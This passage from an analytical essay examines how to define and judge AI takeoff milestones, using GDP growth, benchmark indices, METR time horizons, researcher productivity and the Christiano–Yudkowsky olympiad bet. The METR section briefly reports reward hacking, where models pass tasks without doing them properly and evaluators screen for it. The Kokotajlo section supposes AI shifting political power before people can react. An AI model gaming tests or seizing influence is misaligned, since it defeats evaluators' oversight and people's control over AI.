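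McCaslin and colleagues took four of their best questions and asked seven superforecasters for the probability of each of the 16 possible combinations of results, and for the risk of extinction in each. When the superforecasters had considered the four events separately, their estimates of the risk rose by average factors of 1.9, 2.4, 13 and 23. Multiplied together, these come to about 1,400, which would turn their average forecast of 0.25% into an impossible 350%. When they considered all four events happening together, the risk rose by a factor of 10.7. The comparison is rough, because a few extreme answers inflate the separate averages and two forecasters had raised their starting estimates in the meantime. It still suggests that forecasters should be asked about combinations directly, although four milestones require 16 pairs of probabilities and ten would require 1,024.

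## Writing a milestone that can be judged

All these calculations assume that the two camps will agree on whether AI reached the milestone, and on what a miss would mean. But a forecaster who loses can often blame something else. If AI misses the battery milestone, believers in a gradual takeoff might point out that a recession cut research budgets, or that battery laboratories never got access to the best models, and they could be right.

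### Auxiliary assumptions

The physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine observed that a theory makes predictions only when combined with *auxiliary assumptions*, such as that the instruments work and nothing else interferes. A failed prediction therefore shows only that the theory or at least one of the assumptions is false. In the 1840s, astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from the path Newton's theory predicted. They kept the theory and attributed the deviation to an unseen planet, which turned out to be Neptune. They later explained Mercury's deviation the same way, but nobody ever found the planet, and this time Newton's theory was wrong. Both explanations were reasonable when astronomers proposed them, because each implied something they could look for.

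Predictions about AI usually rely on assumptions about the measure, the money and the *elicitation*, which is the prompting, tools and computing budget that testers use to get a model's best performance. Forecasters can write down these assumptions beforehand and decide what happens if one fails.

The rule for handling missing figures affects how informative a milestone is. Suppose there is a 30% chance, on either view of takeoff, that the only organization measuring battery research will stop publishing its figures. If missing figures count as a miss, the chance of success falls from 60% to 42% under gradual takeoff and from 10% to 7% under sudden takeoff. A success would still favor gradual takeoff by 6 to 1, but a miss would favor sudden takeoff by only 1.6 to 1, down from 2.25 to 1. The information an undecided person can expect from the milestone drops from 0.21 bits to 0.13. If missing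 figures void the test instead, it drops to 0.15 bits.

Voiding is risky if the figures are missing for a reason related to takeoff. A laboratory might stop publishing because its research had started to speed up. Naming a second source in advance is safer.

### Output growth

Economic output has no ceiling, official statisticians measure it, and no AI company can train a model to score well on it. Christiano's criterion uses economic output, so it bears on the shape of takeoff as well as on how fast AI spreads through the economy. But output may change too late to be a useful milestone.

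Daniel Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) argues that economic growth may pick up only after the *point of no return*, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Kokotajlo reasons that AI would cause both, but perhaps through different abilities and after different delays. A system that costs a million dollars a day to run is too expensive to replace ordinary workers, yet a single copy might be enough to steer a political faction. Accelerating the economy requires new products and factories, which take years, while power can shift faster, as when Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. Rival governments might also keep their best AI off the market.

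Kokotajlo finds a precedent in European colonialism. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output was still on roughly the path it had followed since antiquity. Growth picked up noticeably only around 1850. The example shows that power can shift long before growth figures do, but Kokotajlo warns against relying heavily on the analogy, and one case can't establish how likely such a delay is for AI.

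A delay could also make Christiano's criterion give the wrong answer. In one of Kokotajlo's scenarios, weaker AI is famous and profitable for years, but companies deploy it too slowly to affect world output. Growth then rises from 3% a year to 300% with no period of around 30% in between. The criterion would classify this takeoff as sudden even though everyone had years of warning.

Kokotajlo would rather define a slow takeoff by conditions before the point of no return, such as whether smaller failures give people a chance to learn and whether several projects share the lead. He accepts that these conditions lack precise criteria, but thinks it better to sharpen a definition that captures what matters than to adopt a precise one that doesn't. This is a good way to choose a concept, but someone still has to sharpen the definition before it can serve as a milestone. For example, "several projects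 share the lead" might become "at least three companies have released models within ten points of the top score on a named index".

Forecasters can also explain away low growth by blaming regulation, which Yudkowsky expected to hold AI products back. *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* describes people who, on the same grounds, give the gradual view no credit for ChatGPT. Anyone who makes this argument could name in advance some lightly regulated industries where growth should be rapid if regulation is the only thing holding AI back.

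### Benchmark indices

Benchmarks measure what AI can do under test conditions. They therefore provide evidence about how long AI takes to get from one level of ability to another and whether that ability jumps, but not about whether anyone uses AI.

Leading models soon score close to the maximum on an individual benchmark, which leaves little room to measure further progress. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that leading models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and that differences this small could be noise. On a harder replacement called Humanity's Last Exam, the best score rose from 13.4% in early 2025 to 44.7% about a year later.

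An index stays useful longer than a single benchmark because it combines many benchmarks of different difficulty, so the harder ones can still measure progress after models approach the maximum score on the easier ones. Epoch AI's main index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), combines 37. Its units mean little by themselves, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores about 130 and GPT-5 about 150, so a milestone of "ten more points" requires half the improvement between those two models.

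The mix of benchmarks can determine whether an index shows a jump. Benjamin Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic's own version of the index showed about six months of progress in two months when the company released Claude Mythos Preview, while outsiders' estimates on Epoch AI's scale put the model roughly on trend. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and more tasks that models must do independently. A forecaster who can choose between the two indices afterwards can report either an acceleration or a continuation of the trend.

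Companies can also raise an index by training hard on the kinds of tasks it contains, without making AI more useful in general. A milestone meant to show general ability should include some tasks that developers have little reason to target.

### METR's time horizon

METR's *time horizon* expresses ability as a length of time. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, at which a model has an even chance of success. METR gives each model many tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and fits this curve to the results:

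Probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *t* is the time a human needs for the task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

A milestone such as "a 12-hour time horizon" is ambiguous unless it states the required reliability. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% reliability but only a little over one hour at 80%. One commenter on *METR Time Horizons*, an essay about the trend, noticed that the model's 80% result was close to the existing trend line, even though its 50% result had attracted a lot of attention.

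A 12-hour horizon does not mean that AI can work unsupervised for 12 hours, or that it can do whatever an employee does in that time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and that its human times are closer to those of a new hire or freelancer than to those of someone who knows the project. Real work is usually messier. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) compared horizons estimated from benchmark index scores with figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their internal use of AI. At 80% reliability, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam calculated these ratios using his own conversions between unlike measures, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. But even a ratio a third as large would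 matter to a forecast about automating research.

#### When the ruler is too short

The time horizon can also saturate. In early 2026, METR's suite had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and by May METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

A forecast by Cotra ran into this problem. In January 2026, she predicted that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance of it being below 15 hours and a 20% chance of it being above 40. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 arrived within weeks. It was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which contains her low, middle and high forecasts. She concluded that she had been much too conservative, but the interval was too wide to determine by how much.

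Choices in the analysis matter more when a model is near the top of the task suite. METR (2026) tested several in March. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 12 hours to just over seven. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%. METR also recalculated the 50% horizon as if Opus 4.6 had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this could only improve the model's results, it reduced the horizon from 12 hours to nine, because perfect results on short tasks made the fitted curve fall more steeply on long ones.

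Models can also get a passing score without doing the task properly, which is called *reward hacking*. METR uses software and human reviewers to look for this. In its January revision of the suite, METR (2026) changed or removed tasks that were confusing, easy to hack or wrongly scored, more than doubled the number of tasks lasting at least eight hours, and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. A milestone should therefore name the version of the suite or specify that METR's latest version applies.

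In November 2026, METR extended its measurements to much longer and more open-ended work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities needed for AI research are also getting harder to measure. In one task, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). That result is more direct evidence about research taste, which the AI Futures Project considers crucial to takeoff, than another doubling of the time horizon on coding tasks would be.

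#### Levels, trends and a forecast that moves by 21 years

METR's doubling time is more dependable than its time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take on the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. A prediction that "the horizon will double in under three months" is therefore better than one that "the horizon will reach 100 hours". The doubling time could also be wrong if METR recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, a possibility that remains untested.

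Even a well-measured trend may not determine a forecast. METR found that changing one parameter, the doubling difficulty growth factor, could move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. This parameter sets how much harder or easier each doubling of the time horizon is than the one before.

A simplified calculation shows why it matters. Suppose a model has a 12-hour horizon, the next doubling takes four months, and each later doubling takes a constant multiple of the time the previous one took.

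| Factor | Three doublings (4 days of nonstop human work) | Fourteen doublings (about 98 working years) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11 months | 2.6 years |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 4.7 years |
| 1.1 | 13 months | 9.3 years |

The forecasts differ by little more than two months after three doublings, which measurement noise could easily hide, but by almost seven years after fourteen. METR suspects that the time horizon is too poorly defined to determine the parameter, and would rather rely on direct estimates of how much AI speeds up research.

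### Researcher productivity

Measurements of researcher productivity come closest to capturing the feedback loop that could cause a software intelligence explosion. But "AI makes researchers twice as productive" can mean at least two things: that each person gets through twice as much work, or that the whole field advances twice as fast. In a survey that Todd cites, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude Mythos Preview had multiplied their own output by a geometric mean of four. Anthropic estimated that the overall pace of progress would less than double as a result, because research also needs computing power. A milestone of "doubled productivity" would therefore have been met only under the first meaning.

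The fourfold figure is probably too high. Todd notes that software engineers in a METR study greatly overestimated how much AI helped them. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates that AI really multiplies labor productivity by around 1.6, which Todd thinks would multiply the speed of overall progress by only about 1.2.

Surveys are easy to run but give weak evidence. When METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey, it criticized the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options, and found that the company had counted one missing answer as a "no". Controlled trials give better evidence but take more effort, and fair comparisons will become harder to find as researchers forget how to work without AI. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) recommends combining such trials with records of how researchers spend their time, how many researchers a company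 employs, and what share of its research budget it spends on capital. Combining these measures helps because none is reliable enough alone and their errors differ.

Milestones are also hard to judge because the best evidence is inside the companies. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. If a milestone depends on private data, both sides should agree beforehand to accept the verdict of someone who can see the data.

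It also helps to say which part of the feedback loop a productivity milestone tests. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the loop into three steps: better AI supplies more research labor, more labor produces more research in total, and more research produces better AI. A company where AI does most of the work has strong evidence about the first step, but computing power could still limit the second, or ideas could be getting harder to find in the third. Davidson therefore treats a large gain in research labor as strong evidence that full automation is near, but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion will follow.

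### How the choice of scale creates a jump

A test of sudden takeoff has to define what counts as a jump, and a dispute over language models shows how hard that is. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described *emergent abilities*, which are absent in small models and appear suddenly in larger ones. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied a year later that the apparent suddenness might result from the choice of measure.

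Suppose a model has to produce a ten-digit answer and gets credit only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right 50% of the time, independently of the others, it will get the whole answer right about once in a thousand attempts. At 90% per digit, it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 99%, 90% of the time. Steady improvement in per-digit accuracy therefore looks like a sudden jump when only whole answers are counted. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a simpler example, with a score that rises smoothly with the size of the model and a pass mark. The pass result jumps from 0 to 1 at the mark, although nothing unusual happens to the score there.

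Later work found that the measure was only part of the explanation. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) replaced right-or-wrong marking on two exams with continuous measures, such as the probability a model assigned to the correct answer. Performance still stayed flat until the model's prediction error in training fell below a certain level, and then began to improve. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that models with different random starting points, all trained to do addition, fell into separate clusters of good and bad performers, even on a continuous measure of error.

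Both sides therefore had a point. Someone who predicts sudden takeoff shouldn't get credit for a jump that disappears when the scoring method changes. But the pass mark may be what matters in practice, since a bank can't use software that gets nine digits out of ten right. Ability could then improve gradually while its effect on the world arrived suddenly, so forecasters need to say whether they are predicting ability or its effect.

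The time horizon has the same problem in a less obvious form. METR usually plots it on a logarithmic scale, where equal steps represent equal multiples. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. A model that goes from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one that goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A rapid tenfold rise in the lower range would be poor evidence of a jump in ability.

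### Has progress accelerated?

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), Epoch AI tested whether AI progress had sped up by comparing how well different curves predicted later results from earlier ones. The paper covers four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks.

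Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each. The slowest was a single straight line, which means constant progress. The fastest was a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a definite date. Another used two straight lines, one for *reasoning models*, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and one for all other models.

To compare the curves, Epoch AI fitted each one to the early data, measured its errors on later models, added one more observation to the early data, and repeated the process. It decided in advance to judge the curves mainly on their predictions for the following six months. It also prepared the data in four ways, for example by counting only models that set a record or by including all the main releases from three leading companies. Finally, it checked whether leaving out a few observations would change the winner.

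Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across those three, the two-line model did best, with reasoning models making a one-time jump and then improving two to three times as fast as other models. On WeirdML, a single straight line did best. WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers had not been training models for. But it also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis might have missed a real change.

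This is a much better test than drawing a line through a chart, because each curve had to predict data it had not been fitted to, which protects against curves that fit noise. It does not fully solve the problem of Mayo's Texan, who painted his targets after shooting. Epoch AI chose its eight candidates in 2026, when everybody already knew that reasoning models had done well, so hindsight could have influenced the choice.

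The result provides little evidence about whether AI is now speeding up its own development. People could have invented reasoning models without any help from AI, and the acceleration appeared in mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers, which makes training easier. Several accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate, which is the important question for takeoff. Two straight lines imply one change of pace and then steady progress, while a hyperbola implies ever faster progress. A forecaster could turn the comparison into a severe test by publishing both curves' predictions for the next year, with margins of error, before that year's models come out.

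### A growth bet as a drafting example

In August 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill, the economist Benjamin Moll and three other people bet on whether American output per person would grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033. A report for Open Philanthropy uses a higher threshold for "explosive" growth, 30% a year for the whole world, but also notes that growth per person in the leading economies has been steady for 150 years. A 15% rise would be far outside that experience.

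The terms, *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), show how much work a seemingly simple milestone needs. They name an official quarterly series, adjusted for inflation, and say that MacAskill's side wins as soon as one quarter qualifies. Several clauses deal with results that would otherwise cause an argument:

- Growth counts only from the previous peak, meaning the highest quarter up to a year earlier. If output per person fell from 100 to 85 in a recession and returned to 100 a year later, it would have grown by almost 18%, but it would be no higher than before, so the recovery wouldn't count.
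- Only human beings count as people. If official statistics ever included AI systems in the population, output per person could collapse on paper in the middle of a boom.
- If growth comes out between 14.5% and 15.5%, the bettors will wait for the statistics agency's third estimate. Once they have settled the bet, later revisions don't matter.

The bettors have not yet chosen the neutral arbiter who will decide disputes, for instance if the agency abandons the series. They will find it harder to agree on someone once they know which decision each of them wants. The terms also make no exception for a war or a government ban on advanced AI, so Moll's side would win if either prevented the growth. That rule is clear enough to settle a bet, but such a win would be little evidence that AI couldn't have caused explosive growth.

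The bet is also a weak test between gradual and sudden takeoff, because either could produce 15% growth and either might begin after 2033. A second question could use the same data and clauses: if output per person rises 15% above its previous peak, will it have risen at least 5% above its previous peak in some period that ended a year or more earlier? The gradual camp might give this an 85% chance and the sudden camp 25%. A "yes" would favor gradual takeoff by 3.4 to 1, and a "no" would favor sudden takeoff by 5 to 1.

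#### Why the odds don't reveal what anyone believes

MacAskill's side put up $60,000 and Moll's side $240,000. The terms describe 20% as the "implied probability" of fast growth at these 4-to-1 odds, but nobody in the bet has to believe that number. MacAskill personally stands to win $40,000 or lose $10,000, so he would expect to gain $2,500 on average if he gave fast growth a 25% chance, and $35,000 if he gave it 90%. He could sensibly accept the bet in either case, and Moll could accept it with a probability of 15% or 1%.

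On the Forecasting Research Institute's measure, two people who give an event probabilities of 25% and 15% disagree by 0.09 bits, and two who give it 90% and 1% disagree by 8.7 bits, though both pairs could bet at the same odds.

The 20% dividing line is itself unreliable, because money may be worth less to people in a world where everyone is much richer. If a dollar were worth half as much to the bettors after explosive growth, the break-even probability would be 33%. Adjusting the stakes for inflation, as this bet does, doesn't correct for that. For this reason, the economist Bryan Caplan tied the stakes to the American stock market in an earlier bet against Matthew Barnett on 30% growth in world output by 2043. Caplan writes in Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet* that a fixed $2,000 will be a trivial sum by then if Barnett is right.

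Other motives can move the threshold. The 2026 bettors have put no money aside, so each has to consider whether the others will pay. If MacAskill wins, Moll will give the money to a charity that works on AI safety or similar risks, and MacAskill may value that more or less than cash. Some people bet partly for the publicity. Bettors who want others to learn from the result should therefore publish their probabilities separately.

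### A checklist for drafting

- Name the source, the version of the measure and a substitute in case publication stops.
- Replace vague terms with rules. A bet about the "hardest problem" in a competition needs a way to identify that problem.
- List the assumptions about funding, chips, access to models and elicitation, and decide whether the failure of each would void the test or count as a miss.
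- Check that the measure has room above the threshold, and that its margin of error is smaller than the difference between the rival forecasts.
- If the prediction is about a jump, specify the scale and ask whether the jump would survive on another reasonable one.
- Settle what happens with close calls and revised data, and choose the arbiter now.
- Write down each person's probability of success on each view of takeoff, whatever odds they agree.

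## Fixing the update in advance, and the bet on the mathematics olympiad

Once two people have written down how likely a milestone is on each view of takeoff, they can work out how each possible result should change their beliefs. If they publish those changes before the result arrives, the person it counts against will find it harder to decide afterwards that the milestone never mattered. A *conditional update* is an advance statement of what one will believe if a given result occurs.

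### Working out the later beliefs

Suppose Clara is 60% confident that takeoff will be gradual. She accepts the two camps' probabilities for the battery milestone, 60% if takeoff will be gradual and 10% if it will be sudden. Her overall probability for the milestone is therefore 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 10%, or 40%. The gradual case contributes 36 of those 40 points, so a success should raise her confidence in gradual takeoff to 36/40, or 90%. It also contributes 24 of the 60 points for a miss, so a miss should lower her confidence to 24/60, or 40%.

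She can check the answer, because her average later belief has to equal her present one:

Belief now = P(success) × belief after success + P(miss) × belief after a miss

Here 0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 40% comes to 60%, as it should.

The check is useful because people tend to say only what they would believe after a dramatic success. If Clara promised to move to 90% after a success but stay at 60% after a miss, her average later belief would be 72%, so she should already be at 72%.

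Results often fall between success and failure. For example, AI might speed up battery research by 50% without doubling its pace. Clara can prepare for this by dividing the possible results into more categories and giving each one a probability under each view.

| Pace of battery research by the end of 2028 | Chance if gradual | Chance if sudden | Clara's belief in gradual takeoff afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
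| At least doubles | 60% | 10% | 90% |
| Rises by at least half but does not double | 25% | 15% | 71% |
| Rises by less than half | 15% | 75% | 23% |

If she had counted everything short of doubling as a miss, a 60% increase would have lowered her confidence in gradual takeoff from 60% to 40%, even though such an increase is evidence for it.

### How Christiano and Yudkowsky found something to bet on

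The best-known conditional update in the takeoff debate came from the 2021 exchange between Christiano and Yudkowsky and concerned the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for the world's best high-school mathematicians. Contestants get three problems in each of two four-and-a-half-hour sessions, and each problem is worth seven points. The score needed for a gold medal varies from year to year.

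Before he and Christiano settled on the olympiad, Yudkowsky named some developments that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own: programmers of fairly ordinary skill earning $10 million a year, a single AI model costing $10 trillion to train, and the world economy doubling within four years before the world ended. Christiano did not expect many such programmers, and he did not expect such an expensive model until people had dealt with the risk from misaligned AI.

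He was willing to bet on economic growth, and gave a 25% chance of four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045. To let Yudkowsky collect before the world ended, he suggested paying out once the end looked close, for example if output grew by 50% in one year after growing by less than 10% the year before. He conceded that these conditions were rather arbitrary. The two also looked for an event that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he could earn credit for a bold prediction, but they found no clear disagreement that events would settle in time.

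That left mathematics, where both men arrived at their numbers quickly. Christiano first gave about 1% for a gold by 2024, then less than 4% for one by the end of 2025. He raised his figure to 8% after going through ten past olympiads. He judged that a very impressive theorem-proving program could plausibly have won gold in two of them, and with difficulty in four more, partly because solving four problems is sometimes enough. Somebody told Yudkowsky that Metaculus gave about 8%, and he doubled it.

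Christiano (2022) published both forecasts in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* in February, after OpenAI had announced a system that could solve some olympiad problems. He gave a less than 8% chance that, for at least one of the olympiads from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before the contest could win gold under its time limits. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%.

The words "at least" affect the scoring. If Yudkowsky privately believed 50%, stating that number would have gained him 2.6 bits against Christiano's 8% if there was a gold, and lost him 0.9 bits if there wasn't. By stating a floor of 16%, he could hint at the higher number while risking very little. Christiano asked him to commit publicly to a higher figure if he held one, and eventually emailed him and treated the forecast as exactly 16%.

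Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of these olympiads. He would have liked to choose that problem after seeing the exam, but he fixed a rule in advance. The hardest problem would normally be problem 6. It would be problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 3 was combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arrangement) and problem 6 was algebra. Yudkowsky never gave a probability for this outcome.

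Commenters soon found faults in both predictions. One pointed out that the organizers choose problems that are hard for people, and these may be easy for a machine. In 2005, problem 3 had a one-line proof for a program with the right tool. Another commenter, who had served on the jury of a similar competition, thought that gold was much easier than Christiano's numbers implied. In 2015, the five easiest problems were all of kinds that suited machines. A program might therefore have scored 35 points while being nowhere near able to solve problem 6, on combinatorics, which is almost exactly how the bet ended in 2025.

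### Do Christiano's commitments add up?

Christiano wrote that if an AI won gold, he would raise his probability of a "hard takeoff", the older name for a sudden one, from 30% to perhaps 50%. He would also raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040, meaning AI with an effect comparable to that of the industrial revolution, from 25% to about 40%, and give Yudkowsky one bit of credit as a forecaster. He did not say what his probability of either would be if no AI won gold, but the check used for Clara gives those probabilities.

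| | Before | If an AI wins gold | If none does | Likelihood ratio of a gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's belief in sudden takeoff | 30% | 50% | 28.3% | 2.3 |
| His belief in transformative AI by 2040 | 25% | 40% | 23.7% | 2 |
| Weight on Yudkowsky, starting level with Christiano | 50% | 67% | 47.7% | 2 |

The first two rows use Christiano's 8% probability for the gold. The last row uses 12%, the probability given by an onlooker who trusts both men equally.

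All three commitments are coherent. The figures for takeoff imply that Christiano would have given a gold about a 13% chance if he had been sure of a sudden takeoff, and about 6% if he had been sure that takeoff would not be sudden. The 13% is fairly close to Yudkowsky's 16%, which is roughly what we would expect if Yudkowsky based his forecast on his view of takeoff.

He also gave AI perhaps a 20% chance of winning bronze or silver, and said that neither would change his mind. If that 20% excludes gold, the chance of no medal was 72%, and that result should have lowered his belief in sudden takeoff by only about two percentage points, to 27.8%.

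Yudkowsky had much more to gain than to lose. A gold for AI would double his weight relative to Christiano's, a gain of one bit. If AI failed, he would lose about 0.13 bits, because Christiano had given failure 92% and he had given it 84%. It would take nearly eight independent losses to cancel one win. This is fair, since he expected to lose 84% of the time, but onlookers usually learn almost nothing from a single bet of this kind. Someone who trusted the two men equally could expect to learn about 0.01 bits about which was the better forecaster, roughly a twentieth of what the invented battery milestone would provide about takeoff. Christiano acknowledged that more bets would be better.

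The arithmetic can't say whether 50% was the right place to go. Christiano described the bet as mostly a test of an intuition about a field in which he had never worked, and listed several larger questions on which it had little bearing:

- Deep facts about intelligence, since he and Yudkowsky were hopeful about similar methods for proving theorems.
- The reliability of extrapolating trends, since there was hardly any trend to extrapolate.
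- Whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, since few people had invested in theorem proving.
- Whether investors will pour money into economically important uses of AI well before the most powerful systems arrive, since theorem proving is not one of them.

Christiano's case for a gradual takeoff rests mainly on continuity in crowded fields and early investment. By his own account, a jump in a neglected field was compatible with that case, so it is hard to see why a gold should have been more than twice as likely under a sudden takeoff as under a gradual one. He thought a gold would suggest that engineering effort and social facts limit the pace of AI, rather than the gradual scaling-up of models, and that he had been too confident in general about what the future would look like. Those reasons justify some update, but a likelihood ratio of 1.2, which would have moved him from 30%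 to 34%, would fit his list better than one of 2.3.

### Discounting a forecast that took little thought

At first, Christiano also explained what one bit of credit would mean. Anyone who had given the two men equal weight should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano after a gold, and otherwise give Christiano 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky. A commenter objected that this was "far too strong", because neither man had put much effort into the question, and proposed factors of 1.05 and 1.005 instead. The commenter would also have updated more on a gold in 2022 than on one in 2025.

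Christiano replied that his numbers follow from treating the two men as competing experts, or from imagining that they bet their credibility under the Kelly rule, which sets stakes to maximize long-run growth. In another commenter's example, each man starts with 1,000 play-money tokens and they bet at 9 to 1, with Christiano staking 333 and Yudkowsky 37. Yudkowsky ends up with twice as many tokens as Christiano if an AI wins gold, and Christiano ends up about 8% ahead if it doesn't.

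However, Christiano accepted that onlookers had good reasons to update less. They already had other evidence about both men, and that evidence was not independent of this bet. More importantly, the bet compared what each man thought after a few hours, whereas the interesting question was whose model of AI was right. Christiano agreed that the doubling was unreasonable as a prescription and moved it to a footnote.

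We can estimate the discount with a simple calculation. Suppose there is some chance that the 8% and the 16% follow from the two men's models of AI. Otherwise the numbers are guesses, and both models imply the same probability of a gold, say 12%.

| Chance that the forecasts follow from the models | Probability of gold on Yudkowsky's model / Christiano's | Factor for Yudkowsky if an AI wins gold | Factor for Christiano if none does |
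|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16% / 8% | 2.0 | 1.10 |
| 50% | 14% / 10% | 1.4 | 1.05 |
| 25% | 13% / 11% | 1.2 | 1.02 |
| 7% | 12.3% / 11.7% | 1.05 | 1.007 |

The commenter's factors therefore amount to about a 7% chance that the forecasts had anything to do with the models. That may be too low for Christiano, who had looked at ten years of problems, but it seems about right for Yudkowsky, whose number was twice Christiano's. Yudkowsky had a reason to go higher, since he suspected that theorem proving was missing one key trick, but his view of takeoff didn't imply 16% rather than 12% or 30%.

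A discount is credible only if the forecasters announce it before the result, because the loser of any bet can claim afterwards that he hadn't thought hard about it. Christiano's doubts were on record more than three years before he lost.

### Arguments over the terms

The bet's terms remained ambiguous for years. Yudkowsky had spoken of the technical capability existing "by end of 2025", while Christiano's version required an AI built before the olympiad it attempted. Traders argued about this in early 2025 on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market on the bet. One thought a new OpenAI model should count if it won gold on the 2024 problems without having seen them in training. Others answered that the model was built too late for the 2024 contest. Christiano ruled that only the 2025 olympiad now mattered.

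Shortly before that contest he posted detailed rules on Manifold. An AI could write its proofs in ordinary language or in a formal language that a computer can check. It could draft many proofs but submit only one for each problem, and there would be no partial credit. Its developers could not adjust it after seeing the problems, or make a hundred full attempts and report the best. If the grading was seriously in doubt, he would settle the bet at his own probability that the answers deserved a gold. He added that he would have given 10% instead of 8% if developers had been allowed to attempt the 2025 problems until the end of the year, so that ambiguity changed his estimate by only two percentage points. Allowing developers to use any past olympiad at any time would have made a gold far more likely.

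The rule for choosing the hardest problem had already proved useful in 2024. That year, Google DeepMind's specialized systems reached silver-medal standard, though they took longer than the contest allows. According to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?*, written before the 2025 contest, one of these systems, AlphaProof, solved problems 1, 2 and 6. Under Christiano's rule, the hardest problem was problem 3, which the systems did not solve, because problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. Anyone who remembered only that problem 6 is usually the hardest might have declared his 4% prediction refuted, at least in spirit.

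### The result

Traders on Manifold put the chance of a gold at the 2025 olympiad above 80% early in the year, but at 45% shortly before the event. On July 19, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved the first five of the six problems, scoring 35 points out of 42, the minimum for a gold. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) collects both companies' statements. Both systems were language models that wrote proofs in ordinary English within the time limit set for human contestants. The olympiad's own graders marked Google's answers, and its president confirmed the score. OpenAI had not arranged official marking, so it asked three former medalists to grade its answers.

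The mathematician Terence Tao warned against reading too much into such announcements. He pointed out that a team of students would do far better if its leader could give them extra days, rewrite the questions, let them work together, or submit only the best of their answers. The leader could also quietly withdraw the team if it failed. Tao declined to comment on any result whose method the company had not disclosed beforehand.

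Christiano's rules dealt with several of these complaints in advance by limiting time, rewriting and repeated attempts. They did not stop a company from keeping quiet about a failure, which would distort a comparison between companies but hardly affects a bet on whether any AI could win gold. A bigger weakness is that outsiders had to take OpenAI's word for how it ran its model. Google's official score makes this less important, because the bet required only one valid gold.

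Christiano accepted the result, and the market resolved in Yudkowsky's favor, as a later comment under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records.

Neither company's model solved problem 6. Under Christiano's rule this was the hardest problem, because it was combinatorics and problem 3 was number theory, so the event to which he had given 4% did not happen. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* therefore calls the outcome of the challenge less than clear-cut. The bet on gold seems clear enough, because Christiano had given the two events separate probabilities and lost on the one that Yudkowsky had also forecast. Yudkowsky had made no prediction about the hardest problem, so Christiano's success there did not improve his score against Yudkowsky. Even if Yudkowsky had given that event 12%, Christiano would have recovered only about 0.13 bits.

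### What the gold was evidence for

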